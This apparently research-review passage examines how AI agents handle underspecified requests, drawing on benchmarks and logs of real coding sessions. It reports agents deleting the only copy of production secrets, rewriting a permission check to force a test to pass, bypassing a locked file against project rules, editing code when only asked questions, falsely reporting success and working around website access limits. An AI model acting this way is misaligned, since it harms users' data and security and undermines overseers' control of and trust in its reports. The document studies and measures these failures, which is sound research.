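**Gap** means what a system assumes about details the user left open. Designers tend to respond differently to each of the three types.

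| Type of gap | Assumption about the user | Usual response | Equivalent for Dana's meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable answer will do | Fill in a default, or show the open settings | Book eleven and let the user change it |
| Underexpressed | The user has an answer but hasn't conveyed it | Propose a reading and ask for correction | "Did you want to keep it at three?" |
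| Indeterminate | The user has no answer yet, but will accept some options and reject others | Offer several possibilities, or ask open questions | Show three possible hours and what each would displace |

Each response can fail when the assumption behind it is wrong. A user who wanted three o'clock may not notice that the assistant booked eleven. A question doesn't help a user who has no preference. A list of options helps an undecided user, but one who already has an answer must search the list for it and may not find it there.

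According to Ram and colleagues, systems now tend to produce something first and ask the user to react, whichever type of gap they face. Generating a draft takes little effort, and people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. But systems tend to draft first even when users could simply have said what they wanted.

They suggest that systems should work out which state the user is in and adapt to it, whereas most current systems use a single method. This could prevent many unnecessary questions. However, the system would have to infer the user's state, and if it wrongly decided that a user was indifferent, it would stop asking questions that it needed to ask.

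The type of gap also affects who shapes the final intent. When a system offers options and the user picks one, a different set of options could have led the user to want something else. Few systems record whether each part of the intent came from the user or the system, which matters if users adopt suggested goals as their own.

**Commitment** is the feature the systems handle least. Ram and colleagues follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in separating desires from intentions. A person weighs desires against one another, but an intention settles what they will do, and they don't readily reconsider it. "It might be nice to see Dana on Thursday instead" expresses a desire, and "Move Dana to Thursday" normally expresses an intention. The vast majority of the systems don't make this distinction and act on whatever the user communicates. Ram and colleagues found so little to classify that they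 could only describe what each value would mean in a system.

Better inference wouldn't solve this problem. An assistant could be 95 percent sure that the user is leaning towards Thursday and still have no reason to write to Dana, because the user hasn't decided. Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting and asking handles this case only if *p* is the probability that the user wants the act done now, not the probability that they like the idea. Ram and colleagues suggest showing a preview when the user probably has a wish but holds it weakly, and acting when the user is firmly committed.

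The review shows how researchers design systems and the assumptions built into those systems. It doesn't measure how often the assumptions are right or how users fare when they are wrong. Many of the systems are prototypes, so commercial assistants may work differently.

### A goal graph that the user can edit

Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose showing a system's assumptions about a worker's purposes in a graph of goals that the worker could inspect and edit. The graph would persist between sessions, so an assistant wouldn't have to reconstruct the purpose of every new request.

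The entry for each goal would answer up to seven questions. For Dana's meeting, it might contain the following:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Discuss the quarterly figures |
| Who? | The user |
| Who else? | Dana |
| When? | Thursday |
| Where? | Video call, with Dana's spreadsheet |
| Why? | Finish the report |
| How? | Agree on an hour, get the figures, go through them |

Each entry could also record its status, origin and history of changes. In the researchers' illustration, solid outlines mark goals that the user set or endorsed, and dotted outlines mark provisional or inferred ones. If the assistant had inferred "free Tuesday afternoon" from the calendar, the user would see a dotted box and could delete it before the assistant used it as a reason to move the supplier call. Ram and colleagues similarly argue that correcting an interpretation once is better than repeatedly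 correcting its results, because the correction would carry over to later outputs.

A graph can also represent conflicts that a single ladder leaves out. Moving the meeting gives the user time to write the report, but may delay the figures that the report needs. An assistant that follows only the link from the meeting to the free afternoon would miss this conflict, while one that considers both links could raise it before sending anything.

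Molinaro and colleagues want to combine what people say about their goals with what a system infers, because each source is incomplete. They cite research in which people listing their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. A system could suggest some of these from messages and documents, but it can't infer every constraint or hope. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better formulated.

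The inferred goals would be hard to check because researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare them with, and people's own accounts are imperfect because their goals are partly unformed and keep changing. Molinaro and colleagues propose using the user's corrections both to improve the graph and to evaluate it. This is sensible, but a user who accepts a suggested goal may not have held it before. If the system marks the goal only as endorsed, nobody can tell whether the user volunteered it or approved it with a click, so the system needs to keep the note of the goal's origin after the user approves it.

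The graph would also need regular updates, because a goal can become obsolete overnight and an assistant working from last week's priorities might be confidently wrong. Asking users to confirm every change would give them another chore. People doing exploratory work may not want precise goals, since part of their work is finding out what to aim for.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Information about why people do things is usually scattered across messages, documents and conversations. A goal graph would gather it in one place, where an employer could use it to monitor people or judge their performance. An assistant might correctly infer from a few calendar entries that the user is looking for another job. Molinaro and colleagues argue that not every goal should be visible to every colleague, manager, organisation or AI system. They also worry that a tool for supporting people's goals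 could become a way to tell them what to pursue.

Access controls limit who can read the graph, but designers also have to decide what data to build it from. A user who lets an assistant read their calendar to book meetings has not clearly agreed to a lasting record of their motives. Leaving out private messages would protect the user's privacy but make the inferences less accurate.

Molinaro and colleagues propose the graph but have not tested whether assistants that use one serve people better. They also stress that representing a goal is different from acting on it. An assistant could store "speak to the supplier today" as a goal the user has endorsed and still cancel the call.

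## Controlled tests of agents given incomplete requests

Researchers test how agents handle incomplete requests by building a task with a known right outcome, leaving something out of the request, and recording what the agent does. Most of these tests involve coding agents, because their commands and file changes leave a record. Some tests check whether the agent acts outside the scope of the request, and others check whether its work matches the wording but fails the purpose. Few check for both, so a habit that helps an agent on one test could lower its score on another.

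### Acts outside the request

Qu and colleagues turned their definition of an overeager act into a formula that a program can check. In slightly simplified notation:

Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (W(op) ≠ ∅ ∨ R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

Here op is an operation, A is the set of acts the prompt authorises, W(op) is whatever the operation changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places. No program can work out A from a casual prompt, so Qu and colleagues specify in advance a list of traps for each scenario, such as deleting a particular file. A run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one trap.

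The OverEager-Gen benchmark has 500 scenarios. It includes a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without setting off any trap, and if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The benchmark was run in about 7,500 sessions with four products (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and six underlying models, with confirmation prompts switched off.

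In the tidy-up scenario, Claude Code and two of the other three products destroyed the only copy of the production passwords and keys. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have counted all of these runs as successes.

In another scenario, a user says that a test of an admin page is failing with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. In one run, Claude Code rewrote the function that checks permissions so that it let everyone through, and left a comment where the check should have been. This edit was both a wording error and an overreach, because it did what the user literally asked but removed a safeguard without the user's permission. An assistant therefore can't avoid overreach just by keeping to the words of a request.

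### Why a stated boundary spoils the test

Writing the user's limits into a test's prompt makes it clear what counts as a violation, but Qu and colleagues found that it also changes what the test measures. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had consented to. When Claude Code ran on a model called GLM-4.6, it was overeager in none of the scenarios with the block and in 17.1 percent (13 of 76) without it. With two other models, the rate was 3.9 percent on both with the block, and 15.8 and 21.1 percent without it.

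With the block in place, an agent can check each act against a written list, so a rate of zero shows that it can obey a stated limit, but not that it can infer an unstated one. Similarly, "Move Dana's meeting and leave the supplier call alone" would test whether a calendar assistant follows instructions. Someone who says only "Move my 3pm with Dana to Thursday" may not have thought about the supplier call, and so relies on the assistant to infer the limit.

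The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8 percent of those with an explicit one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .78). Qu and colleagues picked the 76 paired scenarios by hand, and the results on them were unstable. For one model, the rate without the block was 21.1 percent in one round of testing and 6.6 percent in another. Stating the boundary probably helps, but 17 points is likely near the top of the range for the effect.

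### The product and the model

Three of the models ran in all four products. With these models, OpenHands had overeager rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent, and the other products had rates of 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions, because OpenHands tends to ask the user before continuing while the others tend to go ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest difference, with overeager rates of 1.1 percent in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code.

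The 27.7 percent figure may be unreliable. The same row of results lists 14 critical violations but also implies that 8.8 percent of runs contained at least one, and these can't both be true of 500 runs. The gap remains even without that row. GLM-4.6 had a rate of 4.5 percent in OpenHands and about 13 percent in each of the others.

The explanation is less certain than the gap itself, because the products also differ in their standing instructions and tools, and the experimenters had turned off confirmation mode in all the products, including OpenHands. Still, OpenHands' restraint did not visibly hurt its performance. It completed 74.8 percent of its tasks, slightly more than the other three, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

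Two people checked 50 of the runs by hand. They agreed with 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged as overeager, and found none that it had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, which makes up only 15 of the 500 scenarios, so it can't account for much of the difference between products.

### Missing targets and vague instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the request while keeping the correct action and the environment the same. It covers 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a codebase or restarting a service, with each request written in 32 ways. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system.

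The five combinations of product and model acted in 48 to 83 percent of runs. When they acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, or in 27 to 46 percent of all runs. These totals are a poor guide to ordinary use, because many of the prompts are deliberately vague and several of the models are small. The differences between versions are more useful. The table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

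| What varied in the request | Clearest version, or contained system | Vaguest version, or shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What to do | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Requests that left out the target caused the most problems, because agents found a plausible target and acted on it. When a request described the action vaguely, agents could often still work out what was meant, as long as only one object fitted.

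The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). By contrast, Horvitz's rule and both companies' guidance call for more caution as the possible harm grows.

Agents also asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but not always as the action became vaguer. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 63 percent of runs with the second-vaguest description of the action, but in only 50 percent with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target raises an obvious question, such as "Which branch?", while a vague aim leaves the agent with nothing specific to ask about. If they are right, agents will tend to notice missing details in a request more readily than an unclear purpose.

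Software tests can also miss an unauthorised choice. In one small trial, coding agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a program that handles a returns queue and a warehouse queue. Neither the ticket nor the code settled whether the change should apply to one queue or both, and the prompt told the agents to ask if an ambiguity like this blocked the work. In five of the nine runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it guessed, twice choosing the returns queue alone and twice choosing both queues, and all four versions passed every available test. The tests checked only that the old behaviour still worked, because nobody had decided what the new behaviour should be. One scenario and nine runs are too few to establish how often agents guess, but the trial shows that passing the tests is not evidence that the user authorised the agent's choice.

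### Questions treated as instructions

Users sometimes request no action. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A language model then played the user for up to three more exchanges, asking only questions such as "how do we deploy this?" or "why is this slow?". It never requested a change, so the agent needed only to read files and reply.

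Kimi K3 nevertheless changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In effect, the agents sometimes treated a question such as "why is this slow?" as a request for a fix. When asked how feasible something would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, the simulated user asked why Kimi K3 had designed a program to continue silently after a failure. The model agreed that the design was wrong and edited three files, adding a change that nobody had mentioned. The agents had standing instructions to make the smallest change that accomplished the user's request.

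A second language model decided whether each agent had changed anything. A person checked ten of its verdicts and agreed with seven. After weighting the sample to match all 300 sessions, Lim and Neo estimate a recall of 1.00 and a precision of .55. By these estimates, the model missed no cases, but the person would have accepted only about half of those it flagged.

In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only a comment, a Markdown document or a file of background notes, and the person didn't think this mattered. The written criteria count any edit, so Lim and Neo kept the strict figures. If the precision were the same for every model, using the person's judgment would reduce the number of sessions with edits to about 17 for Kimi K3, 8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the order of the models would stay the same. These numbers are only a rough guide because they are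 based on ten verdicts.

Treating a question as a request is sometimes correct, as with "Could you move my 3pm?" Kimi K3 reasoned in one session that a question "might be inviting a solution". That is a sensible guess about the purpose, because someone who asks why their code is slow probably wants it to be faster. But they may want to hear the options and choose one, so the guess doesn't establish how much the assistant should do. The simulated user had no wishes beyond its script, so nobody can tell how many of the edits the original developers would have welcomed.

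### Following the words and missing the purpose

Following a request literally can be just as harmful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries payments. The shop's records show that most payments that timed out had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that builds exactly what the owner asked for will charge customers twice.

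Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which the agent needs information the owner doesn't have, so asking the owner wouldn't reveal it. Each task has five requirements. The opening request covers none of them in 39 percent of the tasks and one or two in the rest. The agent can discover the missing requirements from the files, the records or its own experiments.

The eight strongest models fully succeeded on 61 to 83 percent of the tasks when they had all five requirements in writing. With only the opening request, their success rate at the first attempt fell to between 3 and 28 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64 to 11 percent.

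Part of this loss comes from agents reading requests literally. Liu and colleagues told the same models to treat the request either as complete or as evidence of what the project needed. Under the second instruction, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt. They still met far fewer than when everything was written down, so looking for the purpose behind a request only partly makes up for what it leaves out.

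The 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined suggest why. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it made up. In another 21, the agent's own trial runs showed the problem, but it never fixed it. In ten, the agent built the user's mistaken belief into the software although the records contradicted it. Only those ten agents put the user's words above the evidence. The agents that made up rules went beyond the user's words and guessed wrong, which is closer to an inference error.

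The benchmark does not measure overreach, and the two kinds of test can conflict. In the shop example, reading the payment records is the right first step. But if Qu and colleagues had listed those records as sensitive, reading them would have counted as overeager unless the request implicitly authorised it.

Similar faults appear in everyday tasks:

- In a test from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user wants help with captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the user's phone without checking which device was playing the lecture. When a user asked for fewer distractions while reading, agents switched off the background sound the user had chosen and didn't restore it afterwards.
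- *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants over several sessions. They often gave a plausible answer to the explicit request but overlooked preferences that the user had revealed earlier, until the user repeated them.
- *AmbiBench* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps. One of the strongest completed 65 percent of tasks with detailed instructions, but the success of every agent that couldn't ask questions dropped sharply when the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous.
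- Models that built websites in *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) tended to treat an incomplete description as complete and start building. Missing information hurt them more than irrelevant information did.

### What agents gain by asking

When the user does know the missing detail, asking for it can recover much of the lost performance. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the detail from 500 bug reports and let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Requiring agents to ask questions raised their success rate by up to 74 percent relative to working from the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it achieved with the full report.

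In a second experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. The prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. By default, the models almost never asked.

| Model and encouragement | Asked when the report was complete | Failed to ask when detail was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 3% | 18% |
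| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told that asking is critical | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, told that asking is critical | 0% | 100% |

Llama missed few gaps only because it asked about nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model in the table that became reasonably good at both parts of the decision when strongly encouraged. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

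The burden on users also depends on how often requests are incomplete. Half of the reports in the experiment lacked detail. If only 20 in every 100 requests did, then at the rates in the table Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask questions on roughly 18 of those 20, and on roughly 29 of the 80 that needed none. Users would get more unnecessary questions than useful ones, even though the model looks fairly accurate in the test.

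Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Clar* that newer models did much better when they could ask questions. They based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent could question a simulated client only before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every check in 6 percent of tasks when it couldn't ask, 49 percent when it could, and 75 percent when it had all the requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 percent. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested with questions allowed, at 67 percent.

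These gains probably overstate the agents' own judgement about when to ask. The instructions told them to clarify important details, every opening request was incomplete, and nothing limited the number of questions, so the test rewarded asking and couldn't penalise needless questions. GPT-6 Astra's results on *Ask, Relax, or Act?* showed that current models still intervene needlessly. *CLEAT* (2026) measures how often an agent asks separately from how well it chooses when to ask. Its trained agent asked for clarification on 86 percent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 84 percent of the time. Other methods asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how well they chose.

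The quality of the questions matters too. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked about six but learned hardly any more, partly because it asked for things it could have looked up. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the fault was unlikely to know. An agent therefore has to work out where the missing information is. For example, it should ask the user whether Dana's meeting should stay at three, but check the calendar to see when Dana is free.

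### Comparing the costs

The failure rates for literalism can't be compared with the much lower rates for overreach, because each team chose how hard to make its own test. Liu and colleagues hid at least three requirements in every task, while Qu and colleagues made sure that an agent could complete every task safely.

The consequences differ more clearly. Users can often repair a literal result by sending it back. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, simulated users described what had gone wrong after each failed delivery. By the fourth delivery, Kimi K3's success rate had risen from 22 to 59 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 11 to 30 percent. The repairs take time, and some come too late, for example if customers have already paid twice. But a follow-up message can't undo the deletion of the only copy of a password file. In OverEager-Gen, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 committed at least one violation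 rated critical in 7.4 percent of runs, compared with 2.0 percent for OpenHands with the same model.

Rare losses of that kind can cancel many small savings. Suppose an assistant that looks for the purpose behind a request spares the user a ten-minute correction half the time, saving an average of five minutes per request. If it also destroys something that takes ten hours to replace in one of every 120 requests, those losses cancel the entire saving.

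Some of the evidence suggests a trade-off between the two faults. Of the combinations of model and agent that Ji and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode agent acted most often. It had both the highest share of fully correct runs, at 37 percent, and the highest share of runs that went wrong, at 46 percent.

Other results suggest that designers can reduce both faults at once. OpenHands set off fewer traps without completing fewer tasks. In the shop example, the agent needs to understand the payments better but doesn't need to take on an extra job, because avoiding double charges is part of writing a sound retry module. This fits the layered policy, but none of these teams compared it directly with the alternatives. A direct comparison would have to score missed purposes, excess acts and unnecessary questions in the same runs.

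### Users who do not follow a script

A scripted task needs a right answer, so its designer has to decide what the user wants. But the people who watched an agent work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) changed their minds partway through, disagreed about what was good enough, and had preferences they didn't think to mention. In one benchmark task, an agent has to compare shipping prices, and the correct answer depends on assuming that the parcel isn't going to a home address. Nothing in the request supports this assumption, which only saves the agent from ticking a box. An agent that assumed a home address would fail, even if a particular user needed the price for home delivery.

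Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. They answer at once, usually from a complete specification, and don't get annoyed. In SWE-Clar, another model checked the simulated client's replies for accuracy before the agent saw them. A real user may be in a meeting, not know the answer, or approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it. The overreach tests switched off confirmation prompts, so they can't show how many harmful acts a person would have stopped.

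A scripted user's purpose also can't change in response to what the agent says, though action identification theory suggests a real user's might. For example, someone who asked only why a page was slow might see the agent's finished fix and decide they had wanted it all along, or realise they had wanted to learn how to fix the page themselves.

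## Evidence from real working sessions

Most of the evidence about real users comes from programmers, many of whom keep logs of their sessions with coding agents in public repositories (shared folders that hold a project and its history). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 repositories and identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done.

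The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers exported 14,789 of them with a tool called SpecStory, mostly from agents built into a code editor. The other 5,785 come from an early release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions in which developers typed their requests at a command line.

### How the study found and checked its episodes

An episode counts only if the developer visibly objected. If an agent rewrote half a program and the developer said nothing, the study has no record of it. A language model, GPT-5.4, did the work in three passes:

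1. It read each session as a whole and listed the breakdowns, with quotations. It needed the whole session because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third.
2. It checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 candidates. In some of these, the first pass had faulted the agent by its own idea of good behaviour, although the developer hadn't complained. In others, it had blamed the agent for something the log couldn't show.
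3. It labelled each remaining episode with what went wrong, why, what damage followed and whether anyone fixed it. An episode could have several symptoms and up to two causes.

Two experts checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93 percent of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the search's completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average.

The labels are less reliable than the episodes. The model's labels matched those agreed on by two experts 84 percent of the time for the symptom, 72 percent for the cause and 64 percent for the severity of damage. Causes are hard for people to label too. The experts agreed on the cause only 65 percent of the time before they discussed their differences.

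### Which complaints concern the level of description

The last column of the table is an interpretation of the three most relevant symptoms that Tang and colleagues reported. They did not sort their episodes by level of abstraction themselves.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Most common cause | Possible connection with level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Failure to follow a clear instruction (73.68% of these) | Uncertain: a broader purpose may have displaced the instruction, or the agent may simply have failed to follow it |
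| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Underspecified request (44.10%) | Wording error or inference error |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% | Expansion of scope (66.99%) | Overreach |

The remaining symptoms have little to do with level of abstraction. They include false reports of success (22.58 percent), faulty code (17.82 percent) and wrong diagnoses of technical problems (11.56 percent).

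The causes behind the first row don't show that agents put the user's purpose above the user's words. Almost three-quarters of the broken constraints are labeled as plain failures to follow an instruction, a label that also covers cases with no more specific explanation. Only about one in twenty are labeled as a default habit overriding a stated preference, as when an agent added checks for unusual input to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. Not all the violations involved doing too much, since some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

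One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values. The agent expanded it into a full migration workflow, a managed procedure for changing a database's structure. An agent working from "change this database safely" might well do that, because migrations are good practice on large projects. But the log would look the same if the agent had no view of the purpose and produced the kind of code it usually produces.

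Reasoning traces can sometimes separate the two. In a further test, Lim and Neo continued real sessions with a simulated user. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be locked, and the project's instructions forbade unlocking or editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 did in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then concluded, "I need to work around it." In that session the model did put the task above the instruction, so some broken constraints probably do come from holding a purpose too firmly, though how many is unknown.

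The misreadings are easier to interpret. In one, a developer with a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the visitor moves down the page, and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scroll works well if the goal was to let visitors see more memes, but the developer seems to have wanted separate pages. The agent had said the page would be scrollable, but that evidently didn't tell the developer what to expect. Misreadings that began with an underspecified request like this one make up about 12 percent of all episodes.

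In another session, the user asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent assumed landscape was a fault and changed the proportions of the slides. The user replied that the whole presentation should be widescreen landscape. The agent's assumption was an inference error, and changing the slides was also overreach, because the user had asked for an explanation. The developer in the pagination case had also only asked a question, but nobody objected when the agent treated it as a request.

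Of the overreach episodes, 39.29 percent are also labelled as misread intent. The rest are not, which fits the view that an agent can exceed its scope without mistaking the user's purpose. This is weak evidence, because the labelling instructions favoured using few labels, so the agent may have misread the user even where the second label is missing.

Misreading and overreach account for about a third of the episodes, counting episodes with both only once. So even if an agent always chose the right level of description, users would still have most of the complaints in this study, unless many of the broken constraints also came from choosing the wrong level.

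### Editors, the command line and change over time

Developers usually work alongside the agent in small steps in an editor but tend to hand over larger pieces of work at the command line, so their complaints differ between the two settings.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Share involving a broken constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Share involving misread intent | 28.39% | 24.31% |
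| Share involving overreach | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Share involving faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |

Broken constraints make up half of the command-line episodes but only a third of those in editors. Per message, however, they are more common in editors, with roughly 4 per hundred messages compared with 2.5 at the command line. Overreach is also more common in editors, at about 1.5 per hundred messages compared with 0.4. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each problem's share of episodes by the overall episode rate. A comparison per hour or per file might give a different result, because a single command-line message can set off far more work.

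The contrast in broken constraints and faulty code persists within the SpecStory sessions alone, so the choice of data source cannot fully explain it. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and false reports of success made up a larger share. Only the growth in broken constraints was statistically significant both in editors and at the command line when each was analyzed separately. Because episodes became less frequent overall, this larger share doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke constraints more often.

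Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what is easy to measure, such as code that passes its tests, and that it is harder to score whether an agent respects a developer's stated limits. If so, agents could gain technical skill without getting closer to what users have explicitly asked for.

### What the episodes cost

In 90.50 percent of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44 percent damaged the code or a system in a way that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07 percent, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent helping to set up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user accounts, and its next changes would have deleted the replacements.

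The first figure is less certain than its decimal places suggest, because the experts rejected 36 percent of the severity labels they checked. About nine in ten labels were "effort and trust only", so most of the rejected ones must have been among them. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the analysis on 500 sessions. The two models disagreed mainly about whether a problem was wasted effort or easily reversed damage, and GPT-5.4 found damage less often. Irreversible damage stayed below 2 percent under both models, which supports the claim that it is rare, but 2 percent would still be almost thirty times the published rate.

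The low damage also depended on developers intervening. Only 9.33 percent of the episodes have a visible resolution. In 91.49 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in about 3 percent it corrected itself without prompting.

Mistakes would probably be harder to undo for an assistant with access to mail and calendars, because it can't take back an invitation Dana has already read the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. When agents caused damage, it reached external systems in 7.82 percent of command-line cases and 1.60 percent of editor cases. Of the 11 episodes that were hard to reverse, 5 involved external systems.

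### Interruptions, pushback and discarded code

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, making it about three times the size of the release that Tang and colleagues used. In its Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, pushed back after it had finished in about 46 percent, and did at least one of the two in 50.2 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, which is consistent with controlled tests, where models seldom ask by default.

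Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if it reports a failure, rejects the work, supplies missing information or redirects the approach, so their figure doesn't mean that agents got half of their turns wrong. A model rated 87.5 percent of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Tang and colleagues, who required evidence of a breakdown and recorded each breakdown once, found about 5 per hundred messages at the command line. Much of the difference probably comes from messages in which the agent hadn't failed and the user was still working out or explaining what they wanted.

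The most common type of user in the collection keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent pursues it. Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work. Developers who handed over the coding still cared about details, perhaps because problems kept requiring their attention.

Users often interrupted the agent when it had finished a plan and hadn't yet changed anything. Claude Code has a planning mode, and the step that ends it accounts for 0.1 percent of all the agents' tool calls (the individual operations they run) but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. Seeing the plan seems to let people catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. Other interruptions came after work had started. In one case, a user asked for an update to a README file, the agent began running installation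 commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Questions are also common. Requests to understand existing code make up 18.2 percent of prompts, more than the 12.1 percent that ask for new code. An agent that treats questions as orders, as in the slides case, could therefore often make this mistake.

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4 percent survived into the versions developers saved, and developers deleted most of the rest. Survival was 44.3 percent in the April release, but the newer release covers many more projects and a different mix of agents, so the rise may not reflect better work. Survival is also a poor measure of whether the agent understood the request. A developer may discard code that did exactly what they asked because seeing it changed their mind, or keep unrequested code because they never read it. When agents wrote nearly all the code, 65.0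 percent survived, but Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether that code was closer to what developers wanted or the developers were less careful.

### What AI companies report from their own use

Companies can examine private sessions that outside researchers never see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in simulations based on the company's internal coding sessions, although the absolute rate was low. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid.

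Moonshot AI has said that its Kimi K3 model shows "excessive proactiveness". Lim and Neo quote the company as saying that the model sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or ambiguous intent, possibly because it was trained on long tasks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, including working around access restrictions. It reports minimal effects in the cases found so far. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

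These reports matter because the companies have a commercial reason to present their models as well behaved, and because three of the reports describe the same tendency to keep going past a limit. They give little evidence of how often ordinary customers encounter it. OpenAI warns that its internal sessions differ from outside use, partly because its staff often run the model at the highest reasoning settings, which may make it more persistent.

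### What the records leave out

A developer who dislikes a change can undo it without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some categories more than others, since people tend to object when an agent ignores a rule but may fix a small bug without mentioning it. Overly literal work may be especially hard to detect, because if an agent does only what the request says and the user then asks for the missing part, the second message can look like the next step in the job. The study may therefore undercount overly literal work relative to overreach.

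A count of complaints also leaves out successful guesses. If one agent goes beyond its instructions a hundred times and annoys the developer ten times, while another does so ten times and annoys the developer every time, both agents have a count of ten.

The candidates that the study rejected give a rough idea of how large this gap could be. About 15 percent of them, some 2,060 records, were criticisms of an agent for doing something unrequested when the developer showed no dissatisfaction, compared with about 1,640 validated episodes of overreach. Unrequested acts that passed without complaint may be at least as common as those that drew one. Nobody checked whether the developers welcomed these acts, tolerated them or failed to notice them, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they approved.

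The developers are unusual in that they chose to publish their sessions, and many were early users of new tools. About 16 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the repository of the company that makes the logging software. Some failures are missing from the collection because a session that the developer abandons may leave no saved code and therefore no log. Programmers can also inspect an agent's changes line by line, which few people could do with a week of messages sent on their behalf.

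### Assistants that do other work

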